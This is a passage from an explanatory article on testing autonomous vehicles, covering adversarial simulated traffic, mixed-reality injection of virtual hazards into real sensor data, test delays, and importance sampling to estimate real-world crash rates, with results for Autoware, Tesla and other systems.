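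Liu and colleagues used recordings to model how likely drivers are to take each action in a given situation, and added human error. At every moment, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. This one mechanism produces red-light running, dangerous cut-ins and badly judged left turns. The team then adjusted the error probabilities over several rounds until the mix of simulated crashes resembled real crash statistics.

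Even with these errors, dangerous moments are as rare as on real roads. To produce more of them, the program multiplies the probability of each action a nearby driver might take next by the chance that it would lead to a crash, then adds up the results for each driver. It picks the driver with the highest total and makes that driver's dangerous actions more likely, while everyone else drives normally. The crash chances come from a model of a human driver, which stands in for the system under test. The program therefore favors situations that would endanger a human driver and may produce fewer that would confuse only the software.

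Matching crash statistics is a good check, but quite different behaviour could produce the same totals. The team had no real data to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. They also acknowledge that imitating human drivers over long periods is still difficult.

Newer methods replace more of the hand-built simulation with learned models. *Neural reconstruction* turns camera and laser recordings into a three-dimensional scene that testers can view from new positions. Unlike a replay, the scene can change when the car brakes or swerves, and testers can add or move vehicles. The method can't reliably show anything the original sensors didn't capture, such as the far side of a parked van. A *generative world model* is trained on large amounts of driving data to predict what happens next. It can produce new footage in response to a car's actions, including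 footage of events that nobody recorded.

These models are especially useful for testing end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns camera images into driving decisions. The Mcity team gave Autoware a list of virtual cars, but testers can't do that with an end-to-end system. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their tests with Cosmos, a family of world models from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

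But learned models are still subject to the curse of rarity. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that it often limits methods that learn hazards from driving data. A model trained on very few examples of overturned lorries might still generate a convincing one, but the physics and the reactions of the drivers behind may be wrong. The footage also doesn't show how often lorries overturn.

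### Weeding out unfair crashes

Adversarial testing can produce crashes that reveal nothing about how well the system under test drives. For example, a virtual driver rewarded for every crash may learn to swerve into the system from half a metre away.

Humeniuk and colleagues deal with this by rewarding their adversary only for crashes it caused fairly. They discard a crash if the adversary rammed the other car from behind, or if it cut in or braked when the cars were too close. Their minimum distance for a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed u is

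d = (v² − u²)/(2 × 5) + 0.2v + 5

The 5 in the first term is the assumed maximum braking in m/s², 0.2 seconds is the reaction time, and the last term is a 5-metre margin. For a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, the minimum is 32.5 metres. With this filter, and a second search that varied the starting positions and speeds, the team found 60–70% more valid failures than with the learning adversary alone.

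The choice of filter strongly affects which crashes remain. At those speeds, a cut-in 25 metres ahead breaks the rule, so the researchers would throw out any crash that followed. Yet by a = Δv²/(2d), the car behind would need to brake at only 0.5 m/s², which is low risk on the Michigan scale. The results differ because the rule allows for the other car braking as hard as it can, while the Michigan test assumes that it keeps its speed. A filter this strict removes unfair crashes, but it will also remove some that a competent system should have avoided.

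Other methods consider fairness during the search. *SaFeR* (2026) limits the adversary to behaviour that is likely for a human driver and that the system under test can still escape. *ScenePilot* focuses on scenarios near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable, where small differences in driving skill should matter most.

It can be hard to say which crashes were unavoidable. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine crashes they found with the diffusion model as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². But the braking needed always rises sharply just before an impact because the gap is closing. In these crashes it passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a truck that had reacted earlier might have avoided some of them. Humeniuk and colleagues check at the moment the other vehicle begins its manoeuvre, which is a fairer way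 to judge the adversary.

Excluding infeasible cases, where the car cannot avoid a crash, can excuse bad driving earlier on. Liu and colleagues used the car's normal cruising speed to work out which cases were infeasible. But a car that drives too fast past a row of parked vans may have no chance of stopping for a child who steps out between them, when it might have stopped easily at half the speed.

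## How does a real machine meet a virtual hazard?

A virtual hazard can test a real machine only if it appears in the machine's input. In mixed-reality testing, a computer adds the hazard to that input while the machine drives, sails or flies in the real world. The computer must keep the hazard in the right place as the machine moves.

### The loop

The whole process can fit in one room. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robot car with a camera and a lidar-type depth sensor, which drove around a marked track past virtual obstacles. Their loop works like this:

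1. Four infrared cameras at the corners of the track find reflective markers on the car and work out its position, 100 times a second.
2. A simulator with a copy of the track moves a virtual car to the same position and heading.
3. The simulator renders what the virtual car's sensors would pick up, but only for the virtual obstacles, and leaves the rest blank.
4. Another program merges the result with the real car's camera images and depth readings, 50 times a second.
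5. The driving software receives the merged data and chooses the steering and speed.
6. The real car carries out the commands.
7. The infrared cameras measure the new position, and the loop begins again.

If the simulator renders the entire scene and the merging step is left out, the same equipment does vehicle-in-the-loop testing instead.

The virtual sensors must match the position and direction of the real ones exactly, or the obstacle will appear in the wrong place. A heading error of one degree shifts an object 30 metres ahead about half a metre to the side, which could put a pedestrian on the kerb instead of in the road.

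Infrared cameras can't cover a whole test town, so full-size cars usually rely on satellite positioning. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*, a 2019 article by the builders of the Mcity platform, describes the system they set up in June 2017. The test car broadcast its location, speed, acceleration and heading by radio every tenth of a second. Roadside receivers passed the messages to a traffic simulation, which converted latitude and longitude into its own coordinates. Small errors in the satellite position or the map sometimes put the car's virtual copy off the simulated road, so the team wrote a program to move it back. They also locked the copy in place whenever the car stopped, because noise in the satellite signal otherwise made it drift.

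The simulation sent back the positions of the virtual vehicles, also ten times a second. It shared the state of the traffic lights too, so that real and virtual cars obeyed the same signals. The team used this set-up to stage red-light runners and a virtual train at a mock level crossing.

### Merging a camera image

A rendered image of a virtual obstacle comes with a transparency mask, which gives every pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1. The merging program combines each virtual pixel V with the real pixel R behind it:

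merged pixel = αV + (1 − α)R

α is 1 inside the obstacle, so only the virtual object shows, and 0 elsewhere, which leaves the real image unchanged. Values in between soften the obstacle's edges.

On its own, this formula always puts the virtual object in front. A virtual child standing behind a real parked van would be drawn over the side of the van. That would ruin the test, because the car's time to react depends on when the child comes into view.

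*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) handles this *occlusion* by comparing distances. The system runs on a two-seat electric car and draws virtual pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles into its live camera images. The car's stereo camera estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and the program hides a virtual pixel wherever the real surface is nearer. A bad distance estimate could leave a virtual pedestrian with a piece missing.

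Lighting takes more work. Shen and colleagues estimate the sunlight from the weather, the time of day and the car's location, then shade each virtual object to match. To cast shadows, the program first renders the scene from the sun's position. Any surface visible to the camera but not from the sun's position is in shadow. The results look convincing in side-by-side pictures, although the brightness and the shape of the shadows still differ slightly from those of real objects. A person might not notice, but a neural network can be sensitive to small changes in colour.

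### Merging lidar, and the trouble with radar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, which makes merging simpler. At each point, the program keeps the smaller of the two distances:

merged distance = min(real distance, virtual distance)

Suppose the real sensor measures 4 metres to a wall and the simulator puts a virtual box at 1.2 metres. The merged reading is 1.2 metres. If someone then places a real chair 0.8 metres from the sensor, the reading becomes 0.8 metres and the chair correctly hides the box.

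Many lidar systems store their readings as a cloud of points in space instead of a grid of distances. Adding a virtual object to the cloud also requires removing the real points behind it, or the object would seem transparent. In *OSDaR-AR*, Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) add virtual obstacles to railway recordings. They trace a line from the sensor to each real point to find the points that the obstacle would block. Their recordings combine six lidars whose separate positions are unknown, so they trace every line from a single place. They consider this good enough for obstacles close in front of the train.

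Radar is harder because keeping the nearest reading doesn't work. Radio waves can pass under one vehicle and reflect off the next, or reach the sensor after bouncing off the road or a wall. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, a reflection from a manhole cover can look like a truck. A convincing virtual truck would need to produce the right echoes and change the echoes from everything around it.

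Nesti and colleagues leave radar to future work. Shen and colleagues' car carries radar and lidar as well as a camera, but the two driving programs they tested used only the camera, which avoided conflicts between sensors. In a commercial car, if the camera images contain a lorry but the radar data show an empty road, software that cross-checks the sensors might treat the lorry as absent.

### Nothing to hit

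A real car drives straight through a virtual object, so software has to detect the collision. Shen and colleagues draw a box around the car and another around each virtual object, and count any overlap as a collision. The boxes are bigger than the things inside them, so this method can count a very near miss as a collision.

The method also can't show what happens after the impact, such as a car spinning into the next lane. It doesn't work for hazards that act through the road or the air either, because virtual ice doesn't make a real road slippery and a virtual gust doesn't push a lorry sideways.

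Because the machine is real, everything except the virtual hazard follows real physics. Shen and colleagues give the example of a car braking so hard on a wet road that the tyre rubber breaks down and traps a film of water, an effect that a simulator may well leave out. The test can still be dangerous, since a car that swerves around a virtual pedestrian can hit a real fence. Shen's team closed off the track, kept a safety driver behind the wheel and posted a lookout outside.

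### Object lists or sensor data

Testers can add a virtual hazard at two points in the system. *Object-level injection* gives the driving software a finished list of objects with their positions and speeds. *Sensor-level injection* alters the camera or lidar data, so the software must detect the objects itself.

The 2017 version of the Mcity platform used object messages. The current version allows both methods, and Liu and colleagues chose object-level injection for the Lincoln's encounter with the red-light runner.

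An object list is quick to produce and avoids problems with shadows and reflections. It also makes failures easier to interpret, because the camera can't be at fault if the car was given the other vehicle's exact position. But real perception is never that accurate. Testers can add errors to the list, as Warner and colleagues did in their simulated truck tests, but they then have to know what errors the real sensors make.

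Object lists bypass perception, so they would hide a failure that Shen and colleagues found. In one set of tests, pedestrians stepped out from behind walls, and a driving program with separate modules for perception and planning hit them in 96% of runs. This was partly because the program had little time to brake, but the texture of the walls also caused its perception module to miss pedestrians.

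Sensor-level injection raises a different doubt, since a program that fails with virtual walls and people might have coped with real ones. Shen and colleagues also had a human drive the car while watching the merged video on a screen, and the human collided in only 8% of runs. The images were therefore clear enough for a person, which makes bad rendering a less likely explanation for the program's failures, though it could still have affected a neural network.

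The choice also depends on what the testers want to learn. Quan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation*, decided against sensor-level injection because it is slower and requires changes to the car's perception software. In their set-up, a workstation beside the track makes the driving decisions inside the simulation and radios steering and braking commands to a real car. The car contributes little beyond its real motion, so the set-up suits early work on planning and control. The team had not yet run a safety test such as emergency braking.

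*The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) is Waabi's own account of how it tests the driverless trucks it develops. A truck drives on a real test track while a simulator on its onboard computer alters the lidar and camera data to add hazards such as jaywalking crowds or a drunk driver coming head-on. The truck's full driving software processes the altered data. The virtual road users react to the truck and to each other, so the test is closed-loop. According to Urtasun, Waabi had used the method for more than two years by July 2025.

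If the method works as described, it is the most complete test of a driving system in this section. However, the account contains no test results or comparison with real hazards, and it doesn't mention radar. Waabi also has a commercial interest in the method's success.

### What a delay does

Every step of the loop takes time, during which the machine keeps moving. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the simulator uses a position that is 100 milliseconds old, the car has since moved 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 metres. A virtual pedestrian standing in the road therefore appears 1.5 metres too far away.

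This delay can change the result of a test. Braking at a steady 5 m/s², a car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 23 metres ahead and the car brakes immediately, it stops half a metre short. With the extra 100 milliseconds, the car has only 21.5 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. The test then records a collision that the car would have avoided on a real road.

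A car always needs time to process an image and apply the brakes, and testers want to include that delay. Only the delay added by the test equipment is a fault in the test. Shen and colleagues measured the two separately. The time from taking a picture to sending a command was 388 milliseconds for a driving program built as a single neural network and 455 for a modular one. Drawing in the virtual objects took 72 and 98 milliseconds of that, respectively. Most of the rest went on getting images off the camera and passing data between programs. By these figures, the virtual objects made the car's response roughly a quarter slower.

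The modular program drove the car at only 2 m/s, so the car travelled about 20 centimetres during the 98-millisecond delay. At 15 m/s it would travel about 1.5 metres in the same time, so equipment that works well on a slow car may be useless on a fast one.

The table shows the delays that various set-ups add. The figures cover different parts of the loop, so they don't amount to a ranking.

| Source of delay | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
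|---|---|---|
| Altering sensor data on board, by Urtasun's account | "A few milliseconds" | A few centimetres |
| Radioing the car's state to a nearby workstation (Quan and colleagues) | Under 50 ms | Under 0.75 m |
| Drawing objects into live camera images, with or without driving software running (Shen and colleagues) | 64–98 ms | 1.0–1.5 m |
| Sharing positions through the cloud, with simulators near the users (Quan and colleagues) | 100–300 ms | 1.5–4.5 m |
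| Running every simulator in the cloud (Quan and colleagues) | 400–1,000 ms | 6–15 m |

Distance is an obstacle to remote testing because it adds delay. In a test that Mcity (2023) announced as the first remote use of its track, researchers at Purdue University in Indiana used their planning software to steer a real car in Michigan, about 250 miles away, among real and virtual vehicles. The delays were "on the edge of acceptable", according to Mcity's account of the collaboration.

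A simulator can make up for some of the delay by predicting where the car is now. On a straight road, the simulator adds the car's speed multiplied by the delay to its last known position. Quan and colleagues use a version that also handles bends by assuming the car keeps its speed and rate of turn. Their car sends its position only ten times a second, so the prediction also fills the gaps between messages. In eight measurements taken one second apart, the virtual car was within 4 centimetres of the real one, though radio conditions were ideal.

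Predictions of the car's position should stay accurate even in emergency braking. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² during a 100-millisecond gap, assuming constant speed gives a position error of only ½ × 7 × 0.1² = 0.035 metres, or 3.5 centimetres. But a simulator can't predict the camera's next image, so sensor-level injection still has to wait for the real image before merging anything into it.

Another option is to make the driving software plan further ahead. Shen and colleagues trained their neural network to choose the braking for 0.2 seconds in the future, to allow for delays in both the simulation and the driving software. This may improve the score, but a car adjusted to suit the test equipment differs slightly from the one that will go on the road.

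### Ships, drones and small robots

Ships are well suited to object-level injection. Their navigation software usually receives a list of radar targets extracted by another program, along with position reports that other ships broadcast by radio. Both arrive in standard message formats, so testers can add a virtual ship without access to the software's inner workings, which was not possible with the Lincoln.

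At the German Aerospace Center, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel (*Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*) tested a market-ready system that keeps a vessel on its planned route and is supposed to avoid collisions. A real vessel carrying the system met a simulated ship head-on. The rules of the sea require both ships in this situation to make a clear turn to starboard. The real vessel began to turn away, but it went back towards its route too soon and made a full circle. When the simulated ship also took avoiding action, the real one made two full circles.

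The test was closed-loop, which mattered in the second run. Each time the system turned back towards its route, it created a new conflict with a ship that was already trying to get out of the way.

The real vessel's measurements took 273 milliseconds on average to reach the simulation. The simulated copy was 0.34 metres out of position on average, and more than 2.4 metres out in the worst 5% of measurements. Errors of this size would be serious for cars in neighbouring lanes but matter much less for ships, which keep further apart. The real harbour was a bigger practical problem. The team had to cut one run short because the vessel was heading for port structures that the system could not avoid. The test also didn't include raw radar processing, so it couldn't show whether the system would pick out a small boat among waves.

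Drones break easily, which makes virtual obstacles attractive. *VizFlyt* (Srivastava, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed for university courses after students on an earlier course reported crashing their drones more than 20 times per project. A real drone flies in an empty space surrounded by nets. Motion-capture cameras track it, and a computer renders a photorealistic scene from its position over 100 times a second. The flight software receives these images along with readings from the drone's real motion sensor. The computer lands the drone if it comes within a set distance of anything in the virtual scene. Eight months of testing caused only $125 worth of damage.

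This is closed-loop vehicle-in-the-loop testing. It is not mixed reality in the sense used here, because every camera image is simulated. The drone also flies in empty space, so the test leaves out how air flows around it near a real wall or in a narrow gap.

Small wheeled robots can stand in for cars in much the same way. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) gave each robot a virtual double in the CARLA driving simulator, switched off the double's simulated physics and made it copy the robot's movements. The robots' camera and lidar data come entirely from their doubles. In this closed loop, robots and virtual cars can respond to each other, so a small laboratory can stage busy traffic. But a robot that weighs a few kilograms doesn't brake or skid like a car. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their survey that real motion at a small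 scale isn't enough to show that results will carry over to full-size vehicles.

### Obstacles in recorded railway video

Railways have very little footage of obstacles in front of moving trains, because safety rules generally forbid putting them there. Nesti and colleagues started with three recordings of a moving train, each 100 frames long. They inserted a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant into each recording, one at a time, which gave them 18 sequences.

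Their main difficulty was locating the train accurately. The satellite and inertial data in the recordings often placed it away from the track, which made the virtual obstacles shift about. Because a train runs on rails, the researchers found the track in the lidar data and moved each recorded position onto its centre line. For one camera in one recording, this cut the average error from 89 pixels to 22, but in another recording it made almost no difference.

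Working offline removes the problem of delay. The researchers could take as long as they liked to match the brightness of each obstacle to the scene and blur it according to its distance. However, the test is open-loop, so it has the same limits as any other replay of recorded data.

In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues propose recording the whole line a particular train will run on, building a simulation from the data and adding hazards to it. This suits trains better than cars because a train's route is fixed in advance. The approach is only a concept so far, and the data standard they want to use was designed for cars and has no categories for railway signals.

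## How can tests full of danger yield a real-world failure rate?

Staged hazards make a car crash far more often in testing than it would on the road. Testers can still work out the real-world crash rate if they know how much more often they staged each hazard than it occurs in traffic. They use importance sampling, which reduces the weight of each crash to make up for the extra hazards.

### Deriving the weights

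The derivation starts from the crash probability in real traffic:

P(crash) = Σ P(x) · P(crash | x)

Testers replace P(x) with a distribution of their own, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(crash) = Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · P(crash | x)

This is now an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each crash multiplied by the fraction in brackets. That fraction is the *weight*, w(x) = P(x)/q(x). To estimate the crash probability from n tests, testers add up the weights of the tests that ended in a crash and divide by n. If they staged a hazard 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the real world, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

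The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some chance to every scenario in which the system could crash in the real world.

The choice of q determines how many tests the estimate needs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes the ideal q, which draws only scenarios that end in a crash, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal the crash probability, and one test would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct that q without already knowing the crash probability, so practical methods try to approximate this ideal distribution.

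### A worked example

If a red-light runner appears at one crossing in 100,000, and the AI fails in 2% of those encounters, then red-light runners cause 0.00001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per crossing, or one failure in 5 million crossings.

The testers don't know the 2%. They run 1,000 tests and put a red-light runner in half of them, so each test with a runner has a weight of

w = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

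The AI fails in 10 of the 500 tests with a runner and in none of the 500 ordinary crossings. The estimate is

10 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

which is correct. In real traffic, it would take 50 million crossings on average to see ten such failures, so the staged tests needed 50,000 times fewer.

Ten failures still leave some uncertainty. With 95% confidence, the AI fails in 1% to 3.6% of encounters with a runner, or 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per crossing. More tests with runners would narrow that range.

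### What the weights can't correct

The tests measured only the 2% failure rate in staged encounters. The figure of one runner per 100,000 crossings has to come from another source, such as traffic recordings, and any error in it changes the estimate by the same factor. If runners appear at one crossing in 20,000, the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per crossing, five times the estimate. Further testing won't reveal the mistake, because the AI will still fail in 2% of the staged encounters.

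O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their system's crash probability is meaningful only insofar as testers can estimate the distribution of ordinary traffic. That distribution is hard to estimate for the rare events that matter most. For example, 300,000 recorded crossings would contain about three red-light runners on average, but could easily contain one or six by chance.

The ordinary crossings are a bigger problem. By the 3/p rule, 500 ordinary crossings without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the AI fails in less than about 0.6% of ordinary crossings. That limit is 30,000 times the estimated rate for red-light runners. Nearly all real crossings are ordinary, so the limit on the AI's overall failure rate is also roughly 0.6%.

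An ordinary crossing has a weight of 0.99999/0.5, or about 2, so a single failure in one such crossing would have raised the estimate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.002, a ten-thousandfold increase.

The 1,000 tests therefore support a claim about failures caused by red-light runners, but not the claim that the AI fails only once in 5 million crossings overall. To support the overall claim, testers need to test many more ordinary crossings or have another good reason to think that the AI handles them safely.

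### Weights on a long drive

A crossing with one hazard has one weight. On a longer drive, the virtual drivers make thousands of decisions, and the weight of the whole drive is the product of a ratio for each decision:

w = Π P(action | situation) / q(action | situation)

The ratio is 1 wherever the testers do not change a driver's behaviour. Suppose that at a given moment a real driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in dangerously, and the testers raise it to 1 in 100. If the driver cuts in, the ratio is 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. If not, it is 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01.

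A factor of 1.01 per moment compounds to a large weight when testers alter many moments. A simulation that updates ten times a second goes through 1,000 moments in 100 seconds. If testers alter all of them, a drive without a single cut-in has a weight of about 21,000. Fewer than one drive in 20,000 would turn out that way, but if one of them happened to end in a crash, it would dominate the estimate. With only ten altered moments, an uneventful drive would have a weight of about 1.1. Testers therefore need to interfere rarely, and only when it is likely to matter.

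### Training virtual drivers to attack at the right moment

O'Kelly and colleagues adapted their sampling during testing and produced dangerous events on a simulated motorway 2 to 20 times as often as random sampling did. Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved a much larger gain in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They extended their research group's 2021 method, which relied on hand-written rules. Liu and colleagues used that earlier method for the Michigan crash-rate test.

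As in the Michigan test, a formula picks the driver best placed to cause a crash, and everyone else drives normally. The new part is a neural network that sets the chosen driver's probability of attacking, from 0.1% to 99.9%.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Feng and colleagues gave each crash a penalty based on its weight. A large weight means the tests stage that kind of crash too rarely compared with how often it occurs, so the network learns to stage it more often. They derived the penalty from the variance of the final estimate, so a better score means fewer tests are needed. Rewarding the network for every crash would teach it to produce the easiest crashes to cause, which may have little to do with the real crash rate.

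Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because of the curse of rarity. In almost every moment of a simulated drive, nothing the other drivers could do would noticeably change the chance of a crash. Dense learning deletes those moments from the training data and joins the ones that remain.

In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the car under test to brake. Nothing relevant to the crash happened for the next 28 time steps, or 2.8 seconds, and then a second car changed lanes and caused a collision. Dense learning removes those 28 steps, so the cut-in comes right before the lane change and the network can connect the cut-in with the crash.

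Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and was trained only to cause crashes. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause more crashes, while the one trained on everything did not improve. The team also proved that the deletions don't change the average direction of the network's updates. Under a simplifying assumption, the deletions cut the variance of that direction by the same 99.3%.

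The penalty can backfire if a network trains on traffic that it controls, because the network can improve its score by no longer staging the crashes that are hardest to measure. Those crashes then disappear from the tests, so the estimated rate is too low, as happened in one of the team's experiments. The team avoided this by collecting the training data under a fixed rule that gave the chosen driver a 1% chance of attacking, regardless of what the network had learned.

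### How large is the speed-up?

Feng and colleagues aimed to estimate each crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. In random traffic, that takes about 30 crashes, or about 30/p tests, where p is the probability of a crash per test. One simulated car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of its 400-metre motorway drives, so estimating its crash rate this way takes 190 million tests. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer.

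The car crashed in 0.32% of drives in the trained traffic, so the team had to count each crash, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. After this weighting, the overall crash rate, the types of crash and their severity all matched the results from ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the tests. The comparison used 234 million ordinary drives, so it is strong evidence that the weighting works. The method sped up testing by a factor of about 2,400 at a simulated roundabout and about 940 on 25 km drives.

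The 10³ to 10⁵ figure also covers tests with a real car. A Lincoln running an older version of Autoware drove among virtual cars on two tracks. Its estimated crash rate reached the required precision after 156 laps on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching the same precision in random traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million laps, respectively.

However, the team used simpler traffic models for the track tests, because even the accelerated method would otherwise have needed around 10,000 laps. A speed-up of 10⁵ with simplified traffic does not imply the same speed-up with realistic traffic, for which the simulations' figure of roughly 10³ is the better guide.

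Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased because the accelerated tests give the same answer, on average, as their ordinary simulated traffic would. The accelerated tests reach that answer 1,000 times faster, but it will be wrong if the simulated traffic differs from traffic on real roads.

### Autoware's skills test

Liu and colleagues assessed Autoware in simulation in two ways. One tested 14 driving skills across 783 cases, each run three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. The other used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate.

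Autoware passed the tests for six skills: responding to cut-ins, following another car, dealing with a car drifting over from the next lane, stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, handling a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and obeying traffic lights. It failed the tests for the other eight.

| Failed skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
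| Responding to an oncoming car that strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a car turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a car turning right in front of it | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

These percentages are not crash rates, because the team chose the cases partly for their difficulty and didn't weight the results by how often such cases occur. The table helps find Autoware's weaknesses and shows that one "fail" can be very different from another. Autoware collided in 78 of 99 runs with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but in only 7 of 273 left turns.

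Passing a test doesn't prove that a system drives well either. Autoware overreacted to cut-ins in 81% of runs, and in 71% of the crosswalk runs it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. When another car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware drove aggressively but hit nothing in 51% of runs. Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can get a car hit from behind, but a test with only one other road user can't detect that risk.

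The team designed the cases to certify each passed skill with 95% confidence, but that figure depends on their assumption that similar cases give similar results.

### Autoware's crash rate

For the crash-rate test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated town. After weighting, the estimate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about 1,000 times less often, at 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile.

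This is good evidence that Autoware was much worse than a human driver in the conditions tested. The simulation counts impacts at less than 5 mph, while official crash records miss many minor collisions. That difference in counting is very unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap. The team also bypassed Autoware's perception, whose mistakes would probably have made the result worse.

The exact figure of 3.01 × 10⁻³ is less certain. It applies to one route, in good weather and daylight, among virtual drivers who may behave differently from real ones. It measures Autoware rather than commercial driverless cars, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo. It may not describe current Autoware either, since Liu and colleagues reported a crash-rate test with the same number of laps and hours in an earlier, May 2025 version of the paper.

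Autoware also wasn't a demanding test of importance sampling. It crashed once every 332 miles, so about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced 30 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within 30%. The same precision would take 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. Importance sampling is needed most for cars that safe, and the Autoware result doesn't show how well it would work for them.

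The researchers also present the crash rate of their simulated human drivers, 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. But they had tuned the virtual drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics, so the close agreement shows mainly that the tuning worked. Predicting another town's crash statistics without further tuning would be a stronger check.

### Three faults in the software

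The laps also exposed three faults in Autoware, one of which was its trouble with the small roundabout.

Another was that Autoware didn't allow for drivers who ignore its right of way. When an aggressive driver approached from a side road, Autoware reacted only once the other car was in its path, which led to several crashes. Liu and colleagues think the software should be more careful when the other driver plainly isn't going to stop, though they understand why it might take its right of way.

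The last fault appeared at a junction where Autoware had a green light to turn left. It stopped and blocked traffic because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. The module that predicts other cars' movements doesn't account for traffic lights. Autoware's manual already lists this limitation, but the team designed the test without using any knowledge of the software's internals.

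These findings are more reliable than the crash rate. A fault that appears in a simulated lap is worth investigating no matter how common the situation is in real traffic, and the developers can confirm it by checking the code. They don't need to weight the faults, though they might do so to decide which to fix first if the list is long.

### The Tesla and the Lincoln

On the real track, the Tesla, running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, passed all ten of its cases, five with the left-turning dummy car and five with the dummy child. If the cases had been drawn at random from all such encounters, ten passes would show with 95% confidence only that the Tesla fails in less than 26% of them.

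The result suggests that the Tesla is better than Autoware at these two skills, which Autoware failed in 56% and 79% of simulated runs. A car with those failure rates would pass all ten cases less than once in 100,000 attempts. The comparison is rough, because Autoware faced different cases, in simulation and at a lower speed, but the gap is large enough to be informative.

The Lincoln drove several laps of the track among virtual traffic, again with Autoware's perception bypassed. It had various crashes, including the one with the red-light runner, and Liu and colleagues describe them as consistent with the simulation. The crashes show that Autoware's poor decisions can still lead to collisions when the car has real brakes and delays. Liu and colleagues don't report a separate crash rate for the real car.

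### When the tests miss a way of failing

Importance sampling makes targeted failures easier to measure, but it can make other failures harder to find. Suppose x measures how hard the car in front brakes, in standard deviations from the average, and follows a bell curve. As testers expect, the AI crashes its car when x is 4 or more. Because of an unknown fault, it also crashes when x is −3 or less, meaning the car in front brakes unusually gently.

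Hard braking of this kind has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and very gentle braking has one of 1.35 × 10⁻³, so the unknown fault causes about 98% of the crashes.

Testers who know only about hard braking might shift the bell curve to centre on 4. Half of their tests then end in a crash, and the estimate soon settles at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which looks precise but is 44 times too low. The shifted curve produces a value of −3 or less about once in 800 billion tests, so the testers will almost certainly miss the fault there. They would have done better with 10,000 ordinary random tests, which would have produced about 14 crashes.

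The estimate is still technically unbiased, because the shifted curve gives every value some chance of occurring. But it is correct on average only because a test that hit the fault would have a weight of about 500 million. In any realistic test programme, the estimate would be too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. In one of their experiments, a system could fail in two separate regions, and a simple version of a popular search method found only one. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although its apparent error was often less than 5%. Another common method gave an estimate that was 30–40% too low. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that causing more failures doesn't necessarily produce a better estimate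 than random testing.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three failure regions, in which a standard method tends to miss the third. Sampling extreme values more often makes it more likely that the third region will be found, although no search can prove that every failure region has been found.

The Michigan method is particularly weak here because it favours situations that would endanger a human driver. Testing still exposed the roundabout fault, but there is no way to count the faults it missed.

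### Certified upper bounds

Certifiable methods account for missed failures by calculating an upper bound that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. Underestimating the rate could put a dangerous car on the road, which is worse than the delay and expense a developer may face if the bound is too high.

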